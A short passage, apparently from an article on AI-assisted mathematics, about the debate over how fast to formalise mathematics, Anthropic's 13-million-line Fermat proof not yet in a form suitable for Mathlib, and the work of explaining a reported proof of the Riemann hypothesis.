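In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but warn that formalising everything as fast as possible would probably do lasting damage. The Fermat proof illustrates part of this problem. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the proof's 13 million lines are not yet in a form suitable for Mathlib, so other mathematicians cannot simply build on them as part of the shared library.

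Explaining the new proofs takes longer than checking them. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne speak about the Riemann proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from several AI models. The second draft, dated 22 November, is 265 pages long and derives the hypothesis from thirteen numbered assumptions, none of which it yet proves in full.
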